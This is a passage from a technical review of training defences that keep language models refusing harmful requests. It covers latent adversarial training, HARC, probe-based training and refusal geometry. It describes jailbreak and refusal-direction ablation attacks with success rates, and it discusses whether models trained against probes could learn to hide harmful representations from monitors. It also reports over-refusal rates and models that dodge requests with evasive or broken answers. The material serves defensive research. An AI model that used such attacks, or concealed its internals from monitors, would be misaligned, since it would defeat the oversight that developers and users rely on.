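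ART alone significantly raised Gemma's refusal rate on everyday instructions, from 0% to 11%, although the prompts contained nothing alarming. Adding ART to SEAM raised the rate from 3% to 9%, but adding it to TAR lowered the rate from 13.5% to 5%. ART alone did not protect against fine-tuning, so an open release would need another defence against it.

Kuo and colleagues deliberately kept the training light, with only four examples per step, and suggest that more data and more frequent simulated attacks might strengthen the defence. They also argue that any defence that suppresses harmful answers but leaves the underlying knowledge in the model will remain vulnerable to simple attacks.

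## Latent adversarial training and where it puts refusal

ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART each train a model to withstand the loss of a refusal direction, a type of damage the developer chose in advance. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead uses an optimiser to search for the small change to the model's hidden activations that most damages its behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite that change. Because the change can be in any direction, LAT seemed like it might spread refusal over many directions instead of one.

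### A search inside each training step

LAT splits the model at a chosen layer. Call the part up to that layer f and the rest g, so that f turns a request x into activations and g turns the activations into an answer. The search adds a disturbance δ to the activations, and the whole procedure solves

min_θ Σ max_δ L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ is the model's weights, y is the answer the model should give, and L is a loss that is high when the model gives y a low probability. The sum runs over the training examples. ‖δ‖ is the length of the disturbance, and ε is the maximum length allowed. The inner step (max) finds the worst disturbance while the weights stay fixed, and the outer step (min) changes the weights to lower the loss under that disturbance.

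The inner search normally uses projected gradient descent. It takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then shrinks δ if its length exceeds a set bound. With a bound of 2, a δ of (3, 4), which has a length of 5, would shrink to (1.2, 1.6). Without a bound, the search could replace the activations with those of an unrelated text, and no model could then answer correctly.

Untargeted LAT searches for disturbances that stop the model from giving the right answer, while targeted LAT searches for ones that produce a particular wrong answer, such as compliance with a harmful request. A disturbance that turns a refusal into gibberish raises the untargeted loss as much as one that makes the model comply, but training against gibberish may teach the model little about resisting an attacker who wants a usable answer.

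### Choosing the layer, the bound and the number of steps

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) got their best results from untargeted LAT in fairly early layers, such as the fourth of 32 in Llama-2-7B. But their published comparison of layers used a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, so it provides little evidence about refusal. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) later found that targeted LAT usually worked better with perturbations at several layers, each with its own bound, and they settled on four layers spaced evenly through the model.

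More recent evidence favours disturbing the middle layers of the network. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes a related method in which disturbing any one of layers 8 to 16 reduced the attack success rate most. Disturbing the final layers or the input embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) worked much less well. Disturbing several layers together reached the same attack success rate in fewer training steps than disturbing any single layer.

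The bound is harder to choose because its meaning depends on the length (norm) of a model's activations. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used disturbances of length 15 on Qwen2.5-7B but 1.5 on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. On Qwen, protection improved as the length rose from 5 to 15, but longer disturbances slightly weakened it and increased over-refusal. In their layer comparison, Casper and colleagues set the bound as a fixed proportion of the activations' length, which makes it easier to compare across layers.

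Every inner step needs a forward and a backward pass, so the number of steps largely determines how much compute training takes. Yu and colleagues counted 11 forward and 11 backward passes for LAT, which would match ten inner steps and one weight update. A trace from Chen and colleagues suggests that fewer steps might sometimes be enough. Random disturbances produced harmful output 17% of the time. This rose to 72% after two steps of their search and then stayed between 62% and 72%. Their search differs from the usual kind, so a developer would need to plot the same curve for their own search.

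### Early results of the two forms

Casper and colleagues wanted to protect models against failures that developers don't foresee, including trojans, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour when they appear in the input. They planted trojans in three models and trained each further on clean data. On an image classifier, LAT gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness than adversarial training on the inputs. On a text classifier, it outperformed perturbing the embeddings by only about 1%.

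On Llama-2-7B, LAT removed trojans better than embedding-space training with one dataset and worse with another, and some settings of either method made the trojans more persistent. Casper and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks. Their threat model also excluded attackers with access to the activations, and they warned that a model robust to disturbances of its activations could give developers a false sense of security. Using LAT to resist ablation therefore goes beyond the use they intended.

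Targeted LAT was a more direct attempt to prevent jailbreaks. Its inner search minimises

L_attack = −log P(a | x, δ) − log(1 − P(y | x, δ))

where a is a harmful answer and y is a refusal. The outer step swaps the two:

L_defence = −log P(y | x, δ) − log(1 − P(a | x, δ))

Suppose a disturbance gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.6 and the refusal 0.1. L_defence is then 2.30 + 0.92 = 3.22. If training changes these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.8, L_defence falls to 0.27. Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed only the prompt tokens, and added a separate loss on undisturbed ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

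The table gives their attack success rates on Llama-3-8B.

| Training | PAIR | Supplied opening | GCG | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9 |
| Refusal training with embedding-space training and LAT | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3 |

The combined method was clearly better than refusal training alone, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. But it's unclear how much of the improvement came from LAT, because the Llama-3 comparison didn't include embedding-space training by itself. On Llama-2-7B, where Sheshadri and colleagues tested it separately, embedding-space training alone reduced PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0%, so LAT could add little. The measured success rates also depend on the judge, since PAIR's success rate on the untrained Llama-3 was 54.0% with a different automatic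 judge, compared with 8.9% with the original one.

When they replaced the targeted search with an untargeted one, protection was similar or slightly worse against most attacks but much worse against GCG and supplied openings. This fits the concern that an untargeted search can end at disturbances that only stop the refusal.

Targeted LAT needed about nine times as many passes as refusal training, but over 700 times fewer than R2D2. It also removed trojans from five models without knowledge of the trigger. It helped models unlearn hazardous knowledge, although retraining on two examples recovered more than half of what they had lost. Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that LAT removes the circuits behind harmful behaviour, but said their results supported this but didn't confirm it. They didn't examine how the trained models represented refusal.

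### A test on Llama-2-7B

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, expected latent adversarial training (LAT) to disperse the refusal signal and so make it harder to ablate. They compared the ordinary Llama-2-7B chat model with two further-trained versions, one trained with perturbed embeddings and the other with untargeted LAT at layer 4.

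For each version, they ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, took the difference between each pair's activations and applied a singular value decomposition to the differences. A component's share of the variance is its squared singular value divided by the sum of the squared singular values. The stable rank is therefore 1 divided by the first component's share. The last column below gives the stable rank calculated from the published shares.

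| Model | First component | Second component | Both together | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% | 2.0 |
| Embedding-space training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% | 2.3 |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 74% | 1.9 |

LAT therefore concentrated the differences into fewer directions. But the stable rank hardly changed, because it depends only on the first component's share. The second component changed most, becoming about four times as large as in the baseline. That might mean LAT gave the model a second refusal signal, or only that harmful prompts now differed from each other in some other way. Abbas and colleagues removed one direction at a time, so their test can't distinguish these possibilities. If the second component could sustain refusal by itself, though, the LAT model should have kept refusing after losing one direction.

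Abbas and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for each model at layer 14, ablated it throughout the model and measured refusals on 520 harmful requests. They also tried the directions from the baseline and LAT models on the other versions. The table shows the share of requests that each model still refused.

| Model | Its own direction | Baseline's direction | LAT model's direction |
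|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-space training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues concluded from the column for each model's own direction that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to its own direction than the baseline is to its own. The evidence for this is weak. The 95% intervals overlap, at 13.7% to 20.1% for LAT and 16.9% to 23.9% for the baseline. A real difference is still possible, but if the two results are independent samples, the 95% interval for the gap of 3.5 percentage points is roughly −1 to 8, which includes zero. The gap between LAT and embedding-space training is much too large to be chance.

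That second gap is misleading for another reason. Most of the embedding-trained model's apparent robustness came from a poor attack direction, not from a refusal mechanism that could survive ablation. When the LAT model's direction was used instead, the embedding-trained model's refusals fell from 38.1% to 13.7%. Since an attacker can try several directions, each model's lowest refusal rate is the best guide to its security. By that measure LAT is slightly ahead at 16.9%, compared with 13.7% for embedding-space training and 10.8% for the baseline. The advantage has little practical value, since even the LAT model failed to refuse about five out of six harmful requests.

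LAT's clearest effect was to produce a better attack direction. Ablating this direction in the baseline model left half as many refusals as ablating the baseline's own direction. Abbas and colleagues suggest that LAT makes the model's representation of refusal more precise, so a single vector can approximate it better.

How far these results extend to other models is uncertain. Llama-2-7B dates from 2023, and the disturbance was untargeted and confined to one early layer. Targeted LAT at four layers might have a different effect. Most of the test requests came from AdvBench, which also supplied the harmful prompts for computing the directions, so the attack was mostly tested on requests similar to those used to build it. Its success was measured by the refusal rate, which falls both when a model complies and when its answers become incoherent.

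Abbas and colleagues checked other layers and found that ablation was most effective at layer 14 in all three models. Brugere and colleagues use a stricter version of this check in their shared comparison of defences, choosing the layer separately for each defended model and penalising choices that damage the model's output. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, the LAT version of the newer Llama-3-8B also resisted ablation only a little better than the original.

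### Why resisting many disturbances doesn't require many directions

A model can keep refusing under every disturbance up to a given size and still depend on one direction for refusal. Suppose a model refuses when the first entry of its activation is above 3, and a harmful request has the activation (5, 0). A disturbance of length 2 is then enough to stop the refusal. If training moves the activation to (7, 0), the model refuses under any disturbance shorter than 4, but refusal still depends entirely on the first entry. Ablating the direction of that entry leaves (0, 0), and the model answers.

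LAT's bound doesn't apply to ablation. The part that ablation removes, r(r·h), is as long as the signal, so its length is 5 before LAT and 7 afterwards. A stronger signal therefore protects against a disturbance of fixed length but not against ablation, which removes the whole signal.

Spreading refusal out would also have satisfied LAT's objective. Suppose the model refuses when any one of four perpendicular signals is above its threshold, and each is above it by 2. To prevent refusal, a disturbance must lower all four by 2, so it needs a length of √(4 + 4 + 4 + 4), which is again 4. In general, k such signals with a gap of g need a disturbance of length g√k, and a single signal with a gap of g√k gives the same protection. Within the bound, LAT's loss therefore doesn't favour four signals over one. But ablating one direction would leave the four-signal model with three signals and the single-signal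 model with none.

The location of the disturbance also matters. If LAT disturbs only layer 4, later layers can learn to restore the refusal signal from other information in the residual stream. Directional ablation removes the direction at every layer, including those that would otherwise restore it. These two explanations would account for the results on Llama-2-7B, but nobody has tested them. A developer who wants several independent refusal signals needs training that produces a high loss when the model relies on only one signal, for example by removing that signal entirely.

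### Target-free Latent Safety Alignment

Training can also use more varied disturbances. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier methods train against too narrow a set of failures. Targeted LAT pushes the model towards a fixed harmful answer, and removing a refusal direction tends to produce direct compliance. Jailbroken models also give harmful answers as role-play, computer code or text in another language. Target-free Latent Safety Alignment therefore searches for a set of steering directions that change the model in different ways, without specifying the harmful answers.

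Each round of training works as follows:

1. Start with 64 random vectors of length 1.
2. Take eight harmful requests and add each vector, multiplied by a fixed strength, to the activations of every token at layer 10.
3. For each vector, measure how far the activations at layer 20 move, and average this shift over the requests.
4. Put the 64 average shifts into a matrix, one per column, and adjust the vectors to increase the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values.
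5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has taken ten steps.
6. Train the model for 20 steps to refuse harmful requests under these vectors, and to answer harmless ones as the original model would without them.

The nuclear norm rewards shifts that are large and different from one another. If two vectors both cause a shift of (3, 0), the matrix has singular values of about 4.24 and 0, so its nuclear norm is about 4.24. If one shift is (3, 0) and the other is (0, 3), the singular values are 3 and 3, and the norm rises to 6. Doubling both shifts doubles the norm to 12. Averaging over the requests also favours vectors with a consistent effect, since a vector that moves one request by (3, 0) and another by (−3, 0) has an average shift of zero.

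The objective contains no measure of harm. It relies on the assumption that a large, consistent change in the later layers will often lead the model away from refusing a request it would normally refuse. The rise in harmful output from 17% to about 70% during the search supports this. Some of the resulting vectors made the model answer in code, while others made it answer in a role or in another language.

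Diversity alone doesn't make disturbances useful. Chen and colleagues tracked the diversity of the vectors using effective rank, the square of the sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares, which would be 64 if all 64 values were equal. The random starting vectors had the highest effective rank, about 55, but mostly left refusal intact. After one step, the effective rank fell to 22 while the vectors became better at stopping refusal. It then recovered to about 40 to 46.

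The next table gives results on Qwen2.5-7B. The attack columns show an average harmfulness score out of 100, not an attack success rate. TAP uses another model to rewrite requests repeatedly, and CodeChameleon presents them as coding tasks.

| Training | GCG | TAP | CodeChameleon | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 34.3 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| Targeted LAT | 6.9 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
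| ReFAT | 6.2 | 15.1 | 18.9 | 16.7% |
| DeepRefusal | 5.0 | 16.4 | 20.2 | 18.1% |
| Target-free | 1.3 | 11.6 | 6.3 | 12.5% |

The improvement on CodeChameleon is the most informative, because the other methods barely reduced that score. We would expect this improvement if training against code-like answers helped. The method also had the lowest CodeChameleon scores on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, although targeted LAT did slightly better against one other attack on Llama-3.

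Over-refusal still more than doubled on Qwen and roughly doubled on Llama-3, from 10.0% to 19.5%. On Mistral, it was higher with the target-free method than with ReFAT or DeepRefusal. The test prompts came from OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Training also used other prompts from this set, so over-refusal could be higher on other kinds of harmless requests.

### What 64 directions can show about diversity

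Chen and colleagues built a set of 512 directions on Qwen2.5-7B to separate the effect of the directions' diversity from that of their number. They trained one model against all 512 and another against only the 64 most dissimilar, then compared these with a model trained with targeted LAT, which uses one direction, and one given ordinary refusal training. The model trained on 64 directions matched the one trained on 512 on jailbreaks and in how strongly it refused when they applied the full set of 512. Both did better than the other two models.

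This is probably because many of the 512 directions duplicated one another's effects. Once the 64 most dissimilar directions had covered the main ways of changing the model's answer, the other 448 gave the model little more to learn. This explanation fits a separate test that varied the number of directions, in which most of the gain came between 16 and 64 directions and larger sets mainly added a little over-refusal.

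Chen and colleagues treat this as causal evidence that robustness comes from the variety of behaviours rather than the number of directions. The experiment does show that a large number isn't necessary, but it doesn't show that dissimilarity made the 64 effective, because it didn't compare them with 64 random directions from the same set or with 64 similar ones. The comparison with targeted LAT doesn't settle this, since targeted LAT differs in both the number of directions and how the search finds them. Comparing 16 directions with 64 doesn't settle it either, because a larger set usually contains more variety.

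For a developer, 64 directions is still a sensible starting point, and the computing requirements are manageable. Chen and colleagues report 0.31 passes per direction, compared with 20 for targeted LAT, but they count a batch of 64 directions as a single pass even though it involves far more arithmetic. Their timings are more useful. At 0.012 seconds per direction, all 64 take about 0.77 seconds, slightly less than the 0.85 seconds targeted LAT needs for one direction. However, the search uses roughly 64 times as much memory for activations.

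Training against varied disturbances doesn't necessarily give the model many refusal directions. All 64 vectors have a fixed strength, so the model could resist them by strengthening one signal, as in the example above. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding vectors covers only a limited region around the model's normal activations. They measured protection with prompt attacks, which can't show how well the trained model would withstand ablation.

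## Training that ties refusal to the harmfulness signal

Neither ablation training nor latent adversarial training controls which internal signals a model's refusal depends on. A developer could train refusal to depend on the harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues found that this signal often stays high when a jailbreak succeeds, which means the model still represents the request as harmful even as it complies. If refusal depended on the harmfulness signal, an attacker would have to suppress that signal as well as the refusal itself.

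Two methods from 2026 use the harmfulness signal in opposite ways. HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) strengthens both the harmfulness and refusal signals on harmful requests. The other method trains a model to write answers that a harmfulness probe scores as safe.

### Four directions instead of two

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the measurement of harmfulness and refusal from the prompt to the model's answer. For the prompt, they computed the harmfulness and refusal directions at the same two tokens as Zhao and colleagues, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts.

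For responses, they averaged the residual stream over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of answer: refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests, and harmful answers obtained by ablating the refusal direction. The response harmfulness direction is the average for harmful answers minus the average for helpful ones, and the response refusal direction is the average for refusals minus the average for harmful answers.

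The two response-side directions come from the same token positions, unlike the prompt-side pair, so a difference in position can't explain a low cosine between them. At layer 27, the cosine was 0.27 on Llama-3.1-8B but 0.69 on Qwen2.5-7B. The harmfulness and refusal directions are therefore fairly distinct in Llama's answers but overlap a good deal in Qwen's.

Depth also matters. On Llama, the prompt-side cosine peaks around layer 12 and falls in layers 20 to 28. On Qwen, it stays between 0.05 and 0.17 in most layers. To choose where to train, Chua and colleagues score each layer:

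score = (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)|) · (1 − |cos(harm_resp, refusal_resp)|) · |cos(harm, harm_resp)| · |cos(refusal, refusal_resp)|

The first two factors are high when harmfulness and refusal have different directions, and the last two are high when each concept keeps a similar direction from prompt to answer. For example, if the cosines are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, in the order they appear in the formula, the layer scores 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.19. A layer where all four directions nearly coincide scores close to zero. The formula selected layers 25 to 28 on Llama and 21 to 24 on Qwen.

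The score measures only geometry, so a high value doesn't show that any decision happens at that layer. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness had its strongest effects in the middle layers, well before the layers HARC trains in Llama.

### How jailbreaks separate the two signals

Chua and colleagues then measured three kinds of successful jailbreak: PAIR's rewritten requests, CodeAttack's programming tasks, and DAN, which tells the model to play a character without rules. The table gives the results at layer 27 of Llama.

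| Attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Suppressed | High |
| PAIR | Below zero | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The results for DAN and PAIR broadly match Zhao and colleagues' findings for role-play templates and persuasion. A guard that reads only the prompt should therefore catch DAN more easily than PAIR or CodeAttack.

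The PAIR results are hard to reconcile with *HARC*'s general claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction in the prompt. Yu and colleagues had found that PAIR lowers the refusal signal on a similar Llama model. Both measurements can be right if PAIR lowers the signal but keeps it above the level of a harmless request. In that case, a fairly high refusal signal wasn't enough to make the model refuse. The split was also less clear on Qwen, where DAN and PAIR prompts had moderate to high values on both directions.

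During the answer, harmful text produced by DAN and PAIR looked much like other harmful text. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even when it missed the harm in the prompt. This is plausible and supports scoring answers as well as prompts. But the response direction comes from comparing harmful text with harmless text, so it may partly track topic or vocabulary. Chua and colleagues also measured each attack at the answer token where its signal was strongest, and a live guard couldn't identify that token in advance.

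### The coupling loss

At each chosen layer, HARC computes the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, p_harm, and the cosine between the activation at the later template token and the refusal direction, p_ref. The loss is

harmful request: max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

harmless request: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

with a margin m of 0.5. Suppose a harmful request has cosines of 0.4 with harmfulness and −0.1 with refusal. Its loss is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, and training pushes both cosines up to 0.5. A harmless request has no loss once both cosines are zero or negative. A second loss of the same form applies to the average activation over the first 32 answer tokens.

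Two further terms protect the model's behaviour. One trains it to refuse harmful requests. The other keeps its word probabilities on harmless requests close to the original model's by penalising the KL divergence between them, and has ten times the weight of any other term. The harmful prompts and refusals come from the public training set of Circuit Breakers, an earlier defence, and the harmless conversations come from UltraChat.

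HARC trains with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds new ones, about 1% of the total. Like ReFAT, it recomputes its directions during training. It does this every 200 steps and blends the new directions with the old at a weight of 0.3. It starts with two layers and increases to four over the first 1,000 of 4,000 steps.

No term in the loss links the harmfulness and refusal signals, despite the name. Each term depends on only one cosine, so the loss is zero whenever both cosines are high enough, whether or not refusal depends on harmfulness. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect. They show that the harmfulness and refusal directions became more similar in the trained layers, and that the representations of DAN and PAIR prompts moved towards those of ordinary harmful prompts. They don't report a direct test, which would add the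 harmfulness direction to harmless requests before and after training and check whether it causes more refusals afterwards.

### HARC's results

The next table compares HARC with six alternatives, listing results for Llama-3.1-8B first and Qwen2.5-7B second. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Circuit Breakers moves the activations of harmful requests away from their usual values, RepBend pushes safe and unsafe activations apart, and CAST adds a refusal vector at run time when a condition is met. The attack columns show a judge's average harmfulness rating, rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1, not success rates as *HARC* calls them. If every answer contained only a warning and some general information, the score would be 0.25.

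| Training | Four attacks, mean | CodeAttack | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 / 0.632 | 0.350 / 0.417 | 10.9% / 9.1% | 0.668 / 0.714 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 0.157 / 0.257 | 0.455 / 0.505 | 23.9% / 33.9% | 0.647 / 0.630 |
| DPO | 0.067 / 0.324 | 0.157 / 0.397 | 48.8% / 16.5% | 0.645 / 0.703 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 / 0.509 | 0.277 / 0.392 | 11.3% / 5.7% | 0.666 / 0.701 |
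| RepBend | 0.078 / 0.019 | 0.295 / 0.025 | 87.8% / 100% | 0.551 / 0.462 |
| CAST | 0.355 / 0.589 | 0.343 / 0.402 | 28.3% / 12.6% | 0.559 / 0.698 |
| HARC | 0.092 / 0.133 | 0.290 / 0.340 | 3.5% / 2.6% | 0.670 / 0.717 |
| HARC, then DPO | 0.015 / 0.260 | 0.060 / 0.190 | 10.0% / 5.7% | 0.660 / 0.711 |

Of the single methods, HARC best balances resisting attacks with answering harmless prompts. Attacks score lower against RepBend, but it refuses nearly everything. They also score lower against DPO on Llama, but the DPO-trained model refuses almost half of the harmless prompts. Circuit Breakers comes close to HARC on Llama but does little on Qwen. Adding DPO after HARC helped on Llama but hurt on Qwen, where PAIR's score rose from 0.140 to 0.350.

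Robustness to CodeAttack barely improved. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the loss giving almost no gradient when an activation is nearly at right angles to both directions. But for a cosine loss, the gradient at a given activation length is largest at a right angle and shrinks to zero as the two vectors line up. A simpler explanation is that the training set contained few or no requests disguised as code, so training never raised their signals. *HARC* proposes including such requests when extracting the directions, which is sensible, but they probably belong in the training batches too.

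The coupling terms do improve robustness. With only the refusal and KL terms, Llama's average over PAIR, persuasion and CodeAttack was 0.233. Adding the prompt-side loss alone lowered it to 0.120, the response-side loss alone to 0.113, and both together to 0.120. On Qwen, the prompt-side loss alone did best, at 0.147 compared with 0.173 for both. The response-side loss was included to catch attacks that hide harm in the prompt, but adding it to the prompt-side loss did not improve robustness on either model. It did reduce over-refusal, which was lowest with both losses.

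The training data is one possible cause. According to the published description, it pairs harmful prompts with refusals. If the response loss uses those same refusals, the model is never trained to stop a harmful answer it has already begun.

HARC also worked on larger models. On Llama-3.1-70B, the average attack score fell from 0.618 to 0.064, and on Qwen2.5-72B from 0.523 to 0.148. HARC remained weakest against CodeAttack, which scored 0.242 on Llama and 0.438 on Qwen. At this size, however, over-refusal rose on CoCoNot, a second test of unnecessary refusals, from 2.0% to 7.4% on Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% on Qwen.

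All of these attacks work through prompts, and none of them adapts to HARC. Chua and colleagues' threat model excludes attackers who edit weights, and they don't report an ablation test. There is reason to expect HARC to do badly on one, because it makes the harmfulness and refusal directions more alike. Projecting out the refusal direction removes 1% of the harmfulness direction's squared length when the cosine between the two is 0.1, but would remove 49% at a cosine of 0.7. One subtraction could therefore damage both signals, and could also weaken a latent guard run on an ablated model.

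### Using a probe as the training signal

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a method that needs no examples of refusal. A team from ETH Zurich and Tübingen started with two models that comply with harmful requests: an abliterated Llama-3-8B, and Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1, which has no safety training to refuse them. The team then fitted a probe on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. The probe gives each answer token a score z, which is above zero if the probe classifies the token as harmful.

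Each training step then works as follows:

1. The model writes answers to eight harmful and eight harmless requests.
2. The probe scores every answer token from the activations at layer 19.
3. Each token adds max(0, 1 + z) to the probe loss, and the total is divided by the number of tokens.
4. An update to the model's LoRA weights lowers this loss, while a KL term keeps the model close to the original on ordinary requests.
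5. The probe trains further on the same 1,500 labelled answers, using activations from the updated model.

Tokens with scores of 2, 0.5 and −1.5 add 3, 1.5 and 0, for an average of 1.5. The last token adds nothing because it is on the safe side by more than the margin of 1.

The team also replaced the single probe with 16 probes at the same layer. An answer token counts as harmful if any probe scores above zero, so the safe region contains only activations for which none do. In two dimensions, if one probe scores above zero when the first entry is above 2 and another when the second is above 3, the activation (1, 2) is safe and (1, 4) is not. Such a flat-sided region is called a polytope. In the main version, a small network transforms the activations first, which gives the region curved sides in the original activation space. This network stays fixed while the 16 probes update, and the loss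 sums their penalties.

Step 5 was essential. When the team kept the probe frozen, the probe's loss fell to zero but the models still gave harmful answers. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted together, leaving both on the harmless side of the probe's boundary. If harmful answers average a score of 2 and harmless ones −2, a shift of −3 gives −1 and −5. The probe then flags neither group, even though the gap between them hasn't changed. An updated probe follows the shift, so the model can't lower the loss this way for long. By the end of training, the updated linear probes had rotated by as much as 90 degrees.

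### Prompt attacks and ablation

The team scored answers to 40 harmful prompts with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). These are the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Model | No attack | GCG | Supplied opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Abliterated model | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Abliterated, then DPO on 750 pairs | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
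| Abliterated, then frozen polytope | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Abliterated, then updated single probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Abliterated, then updated polytope | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The updated polytope resisted a supplied opening far better than Llama's own safety training did. On Mistral, it lowered all three scores to 0.01. The GCG scores are much weaker evidence of robustness. On two undefended models, the abliterated one and the untrained Mistral, GCG produced less harmful answers than asking directly did, so a low score under GCG can't show that the defence works.

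The team then tried to abliterate the trained models. The original Llama chat model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.76, while the scores of models trained with continuously updated probes changed by between −0.03 and 0.07. In a variant that fitted new probes from scratch at every step, the scores of three of the four models rose by 0.18 to 0.22, so the resistance depends on how the probes update. The scores are somewhat noisy. On the same prompts, the single-probe Llama model scored 0.22 in the attack test but 0.35 in the ablation test's baseline, before any ablation.

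The changes are small partly because of how the attack works. It tries many ways of removing refusal and keeps the version with the fewest refusals. But the trained models explicitly refuse at most 1% of harmful requests, so the search had almost no refusals to remove. An attacker who searched for the most harmful answers instead might do better.

The models change the subject, write empty templates or produce broken text instead of refusing. When asked for a bomb tutorial, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that "bomb" can mean a delicious dish. Broken text made up a large share of the answers, particularly on Mistral. By the stricter standard of Brugere and colleagues, this result is worse than the StrongREJECT scores suggest. The team selected checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the models' average score on three capability tests. The models refused no more than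 6% of harmless XSTest prompts, but a model that evades instead of refusing could pass this test while giving unhelpful answers.

This method trains the model to keep harmful content out of its answers but doesn't specify what should replace it, so it doesn't tie refusal to harmfulness as HARC tries to. A developer who wants clear refusals would have to add examples of them, which could create a new refusal direction for an attacker to remove.

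### Could the model learn to hide the signal?

The main objection to training against a detector is that a model can lower the detector's score by representing the harmful thing in a form the detector misses, instead of by no longer doing it. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 version of this objection: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz, who in 2025 called this kind of training "the most forbidden technique", advised developers to train only on a model's final output and to reserve tools that read its internals for checking the result. A clean audit is weak evidence if the developer trained on the same signal the auditor relies on.

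The frozen probe is a small example of this failure. Updating the probe fixed it there, but Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, worries more about updated probes than frozen ones. If a model is trained against a frozen probe, an auditor can probably still fit a new one. Repeated updating closes off the easy ways of evading the probe, so training then pushes the model towards representing the concept in a way that no probe can read. Nanda expects that enough of this training would make the model unreadable, although he supports the research and says that his intuitions need testing.

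In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the team fitted new linear probes from scratch after training and measured how well they separated harmful from harmless answers, using 250 unseen examples of each. On Mistral, the best layer's AUROC was 0.88 before training, 0.87 after training against one updated probe and 0.85 after training against the polytope. On Llama, the figures were 0.89, 0.90 and 0.87. On other sets of prompts, the largest fall was from 0.97 to 0.91. The team concludes that training on internals doesn't have to prevent later audits, and cites this as evidence against a blanket ban on such training.

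The result is evidence against the strongest form of the objection, in which any such training quickly destroys the signal. It is less reassuring about a model that has learned to conceal harm, because the new probes were applied to answers from existing datasets or from the untrained model. They show that harmful text from another source still produces a readable signal in the trained model, but not that the model would produce one while writing harmful text itself. The training also lasted only 50 steps, and some later layers did become harder to read in the variant with probes fitted from scratch at every step.

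The team also notes that it did not test adaptive attacks, which are optimised against the probes, and that earlier work has used them to beat defences of this type. It describes the results as a proof of concept and leaves open how stronger optimisation would affect the defence.

HARC is less exposed to the objection, because making harmful requests look harmless would raise its loss. A model could still reach a low HARC loss on its training prompts and miss disguised ones, as CodeAttack shows, but training doesn't reward it for making harm harder to detect. After training with either method, a host that runs a latent guard has to refit it. The host should also keep at least one detector of a different kind, with its own data, out of training. Nanda points out that other ways of reading a model may still work when linear probes stop working, but a developer can only find out with a detector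 kept out of training.

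## Training that makes the refusal direction harder to find or remove

Ablation works because much of the refusal signal lies along one direction and an attacker can find that direction by averaging activations. A developer can try to change either condition. Training on longer or more varied refusals may spread the signal out. Other methods change the activations directly, so that averaging them gives the attacker a useless direction.

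### How repeated openings concentrate refusal

Models often refuse in stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traces the single refusal direction partly to the first token of these phrases.

To choose a token, a model compares its last-layer activation with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. If a training example is a refusal that begins with token r, the loss on that token pushes the activation along

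w_r − Wp

Here w_r is the vector for r, and Wp is the average of all token vectors, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each token. If every refusal begins with "I", training pushes the activations of all harmful prompts towards the same vector.

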